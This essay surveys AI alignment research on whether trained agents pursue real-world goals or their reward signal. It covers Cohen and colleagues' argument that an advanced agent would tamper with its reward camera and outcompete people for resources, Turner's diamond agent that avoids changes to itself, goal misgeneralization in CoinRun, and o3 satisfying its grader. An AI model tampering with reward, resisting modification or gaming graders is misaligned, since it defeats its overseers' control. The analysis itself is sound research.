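"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" gives the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by a distal hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, or a proximal one, that it is the number the camera sees. If the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays a different number, it receives a 1, which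 refutes the distal hypothesis. No observation could refute the proximal hypothesis, because the reward is always the number the camera sees.

The argument has six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the proximal one.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no large built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis.
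- Testing the two hypotheses costs little under either of them.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
- An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, such as a person trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

A small calculation shows how several of these work together. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent has 1000 steps left. The agent loses at most one step's reward, or 0.6, by testing. If the proximal hypothesis is true, it can then gain an extra 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps by leaving the paper in place. Even if the agent considers this hypothesis only 1 per cent likely, it expects to gain about 4.0 by testing.

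A piece of paper is harmless, but an agent that wants to secure its reward for as long as possible can always use more resources. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

The assumption about possible achievements fails for a system that can take only a few actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out, though, that internet access could give such a system many more. The assumption about bias is more contentious, because anyone who could build in a strong enough bias towards distant objects would have found the method that Yudkowsky says is missing.

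Cohen and colleagues discuss five possible solutions: planning only a short way ahead, imitating people, choosing at random among fairly good actions, avoiding risk, and inferring goals from human behaviour. They have concerns about each. Avoiding risk addresses the ambiguity most directly. An agent that rejects any plan that's bad under either hypothesis would have a reason not to cover the camera, at least until an accident showed which hypothesis was true.

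### Whether reward becomes the goal

Cohen and colleagues' agent treats its rewards as evidence about what it should pursue. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) denies that reinforcement learning usually produces such an agent. Turner is mainly concerned with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, after action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $R$, the network's parameters $\theta$ change by

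$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward scales the change, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward or know that it exists. Turner therefore regards reward as something that shapes a network without thereby becoming its goal.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize and grab trash because they lead to the reward. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, because its goal by then is to put trash in the bin. Pressing the button would only train it to press buttons, which would leave more trash on the floor.

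One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it will produce agents whose goal is reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every maze is the only red object, training on reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people rarely aim to maximize it. Turner is right that selection for reward doesn't imply that reward becomes the agent's goal, but the argument doesn't establish which of the accompanying goals a network will acquire.

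The robot might also press the button by chance early on, and training would then reinforce pressing it. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. In REALab, the blocks that stored the reward were within reach from the start, and standard agents learned to move them, though habit could explain this.

Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward and that some algorithms might train agents to do the same. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the formula above doesn't describe that search. Cohen and colleagues' argument fits these systems better, while Turner's better fits networks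 that learn only by strengthening whatever led to reward.

If reward doesn't become the goal, the designers still have to get the network to acquire the one they want.

### Training an agent to seek diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tries to describe how training could produce an agent that cares about diamonds and makes a lot of them. He doesn't attempt MIRI's diamond maximizer, because he considers an agent with a single goal of that kind unnatural and extremely hard to make. The exercise leaves out human values, so he would count it as a success even if the agent killed everyone.

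The training has four stages:

1. The network learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds. It acquires a concept of diamonds from this.
2. The trainers reward it for approaching a diamond. They then replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalize it for approaching those.
3. The tasks become harder, from chess to real mazes, but each one ends near a diamond. Every reward strengthens whatever in the network responds to diamonds.
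4. The agent comes to understand its own training. By then it values diamonds, so it avoids any change to itself that it expects to result in fewer of them.

The decoys appear before the agent knows that it is in training, so it can't avoid the sapphire just to please its trainers while wanting something else. Turner lists several open questions, including whether the diamond concept forms and whether it becomes what motivates the agent. He also asks what happens when an agent that thought it was a robot learns that it runs on a group of servers. Its desire to be near diamonds may then no longer refer to anything definite, which would be an ontological crisis about the agent itself.

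Soares replied that this training would not produce an intelligent agent with a diamond goal. An agent that trains only around diamonds never learns to think well. Tasks that require thinking also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond goal could also split into related goals, including glitter, stones with a certain cut, and being near a diamond. Once the agent reflects on its conflicting goals, the result depends on how it resolves the conflicts, and Soares saw no argument that it would choose diamonds.

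Turner answered that the other goals do no harm if a strong diamond goal survives among them. An agent that decides mainly by the number of diamonds will reject a plan to adopt some other goal, because the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. He agreed that the goal might form around the wrong feature, which he called one of his main worries, but he expected fairly simple measures to prevent it.

Turner's answer about reflection is sound if diamonds already dominate the agent's decisions, but Soares doubts that they would. The outcome also depends on whether the agent first comes to value diamonds or whatever its trainers reward. A commenter on Turner's post noted that the plan repeatedly relies on early learning to shape later learning, and suspected that this influence weakens in larger networks. A very large network might strengthen every goal that fits the training record instead of building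 only on the earliest. The commenter was unsure about this. No experiment has tested the proposal as a whole, because it concerns future systems.

### People who care about what they never perceive

Human beings are the best evidence that learning can produce goals about distant objects. Parents want their children to be safe even after the parents have died and can perceive nothing. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, argues that people are born with very few of the states they aim for and learn the rest from feedback. If so, people acquired these goals through a learning process whose signals all arise inside the body, rather than simply inheriting them through evolution.

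Turner gives the example of wanting to spend time with friends. He wouldn't choose a plan that made him falsely believe he was with them, because he can foresee that he would only be daydreaming. Food is a less clear case, since he thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure unless they were very hungry. People therefore seem to have both distal and proximal goals.

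The human example shows that learning from internal signals can produce goals about distant objects, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. It is weaker evidence that designers could choose those objects, because nobody chose what people would care about. Evolution, the nearest thing to a designer, selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

Still, the results are too regular to be pure accident, since most parents care about their children despite having grown up in very different circumstances. Some features of the human brain and human childhood must make this outcome likely. A designer who understood those features might be able to reproduce them, but nobody knows enough to do this, and a neural network may lack the ones that matter.

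### The agent that ran past the coin

Between 2021 and 2023, several experiments showed that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal.

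In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have picked it up by accident in 55.50 per cent.

The reward in *CoinRun* depends on the coin's real position in the simulated level, so the agent did not fool a sensor or a human. The two goals coincided in every training level. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. Another agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

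The part of the first agent's network that chooses actions had apparently learned to move right, a rule about what to do that need not involve any destination. A goal of reaching the end of the level would have been distal, though the wrong one, because the end is as far away in the causal chain as the coin is. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. A separate part of the network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall.

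The experiments therefore don't establish a distal goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon by behaviour, so a system can have a misgeneralized goal without any internal representation of one. To test whether a goal is distal, researchers could let an agent learn, without reward, that pressing a certain key makes an image of a coin appear on its screen. If the agent then pressed the key instead of fetching the coin, its goal would be about the image.

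Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that bears on Turner's claim. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent had learned to follow, and it kept following the guide even though it could observe its own rewards becoming more and more negative. This is good evidence that reward doesn't automatically become a goal, although the agent is much less capable than those in Cohen and colleagues' argument.

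### What a toad's brain cells are about

Philosophers of mind ask a similar question about animals. When a frog sees a fly, certain cells in its brain become active. The fly causes this activity, but so does the pattern of light on the retina. The distality problem is to explain what makes the activity about the fly and not the retinal pattern.

On a crude causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, which includes both the distant object and the sensory signal it produces. Such a theory also can't explain mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a small fox makes Joan think that there is a cat. If causes alone determine what her thought is about, it is about cats or small foxes, so she has made no error.

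Teleological theories add the idea of biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, even if it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping it. Similarly, a toad's brain cells can have the function of responding to worms even when something else sets them off. But Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that this doesn't solve the distality problem by itself. The cells respond to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, and selection favoured them for doing both.

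Karen Neander's answer uses the direction of information. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but not vice versa, so the toad's visual state is about the worm. This rule can pick an object too far back in the causal chain. Suppose toads hunt a certain insect only when it is red, and it turns red only after eating potassium. The colour then carries information about potassium, so by this rule the toad's visual state would be about potassium, which the toad can't see.

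Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses perceptual constancy instead. As a tennis ball approaches, its image on the retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Many different retinal patterns produce the same perceptual state, and the ball is what they have in common. One could still say that the state is about one or another of a long list of patterns. Schulte rules this out by requiring that the state be about its most natural cause, meaning the one least like a list. Garson objects that this requirement solves the problem by stipulation.

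Garson prefers an answer that Fred Dretske gave in 1986. A kangaroo rat might recognize rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and be able to learn new signs of them, such as a smell. On Dretske's account, the rat's snake-detecting state is about the snake rather than a fixed list of patterns, because the rat can learn new patterns while the snake they indicate stays the same. Dretske conceded that there may be no clear answer for an organism with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium with an internal magnet.

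These theories can apply to trained networks, since several philosophers accept that learning, as well as evolution, can give a state its function. Constancy is more useful for experiments, because researchers can show a system a diamond from new angles, in new light or through a new sensor and check whether the same internal state responds. Function is more useful for explaining error, because a state's function depends on what the system learned to do rather than on what it does now.

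Neither Dretske's argument nor function theory gives designers all they need. Dretske's argument can show that a system represents something other than a list of images, but that could still be whatever its trainer takes for a diamond, since this also stays the same while the system learns new signs. And a state can represent the right thing while the behaviour remains easy to fool. If a toad snaps at a worm-shaped strip of cardboard, function theorists can say that its brain cells misrepresented the cardboard as a worm, but the toad has still snapped at it. An agent with an environmental goal would also have to avoid the cardboard when it could find out that the cardboard was not a worm.

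Patrick Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), uses functions to decide which learned systems are agents. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents because it favours outputs partly for their effects on later inputs, and that supervised learning doesn't because it only favours a better output for each input. But an agent in this sense may still have a proximal goal, because a fake diamond and a real one can have the same effects on its later inputs.

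In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can refer to the world, because training can give them the right kind of causal and historical connection to things outside the text. They consider a body or a camera neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Training on human feedback is important to their argument because it can select for answers that are correct about the world. For environmental goals, though, the people who give the feedback are another link in the causal chain, and they approve answers they believe are correct.

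### Naming a goal in words

If language models can refer to distant objects, designers can ask for an apricot on the plate. The word "apricot" already means the fruit, not a picture of it, and the designers can add that a wax copy doesn't count. This makes the goal much easier to convey than it was for the teacher who held objects up to a webcam.

However, a system can understand a goal without having it, as Wentworth argued with the example of the fusion generator. Training the system to follow instructions doesn't guarantee that it will have the goal, because training rewards whatever the grader counts as following them.

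Evidence about a system's internal world-model can help show whether it could pursue a distal goal, but not whether it does. *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, which researchers can extract from its choices. The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes completely, so it doesn't establish that an agent that sees a room only through a camera has a model of the room.

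*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces between the planets and the sun, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Accurate predictions of sensor readings are therefore weak evidence that a network represents the causes of those readings as people do. Large language models may do better because they learn from much more varied data, but researchers would have to test this for the concept a goal depends on.

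Language models also weaken part of Turner's case. His robot acquires its interest in trash before it learns anything about the button. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about them may already be present, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that seeks the reward signal for its own sake.

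The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen such thoughts, since the late version of o3 followed its beliefs about the grader more closely than the early one. This counts against the hope that a model will adopt the task as its goal simply because it understands the task. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because satisfying a grader is different from seeking the reward signal itself. A grader is also part of the world outside the model, so satisfying it can be another distal goal that the designers did not intend.
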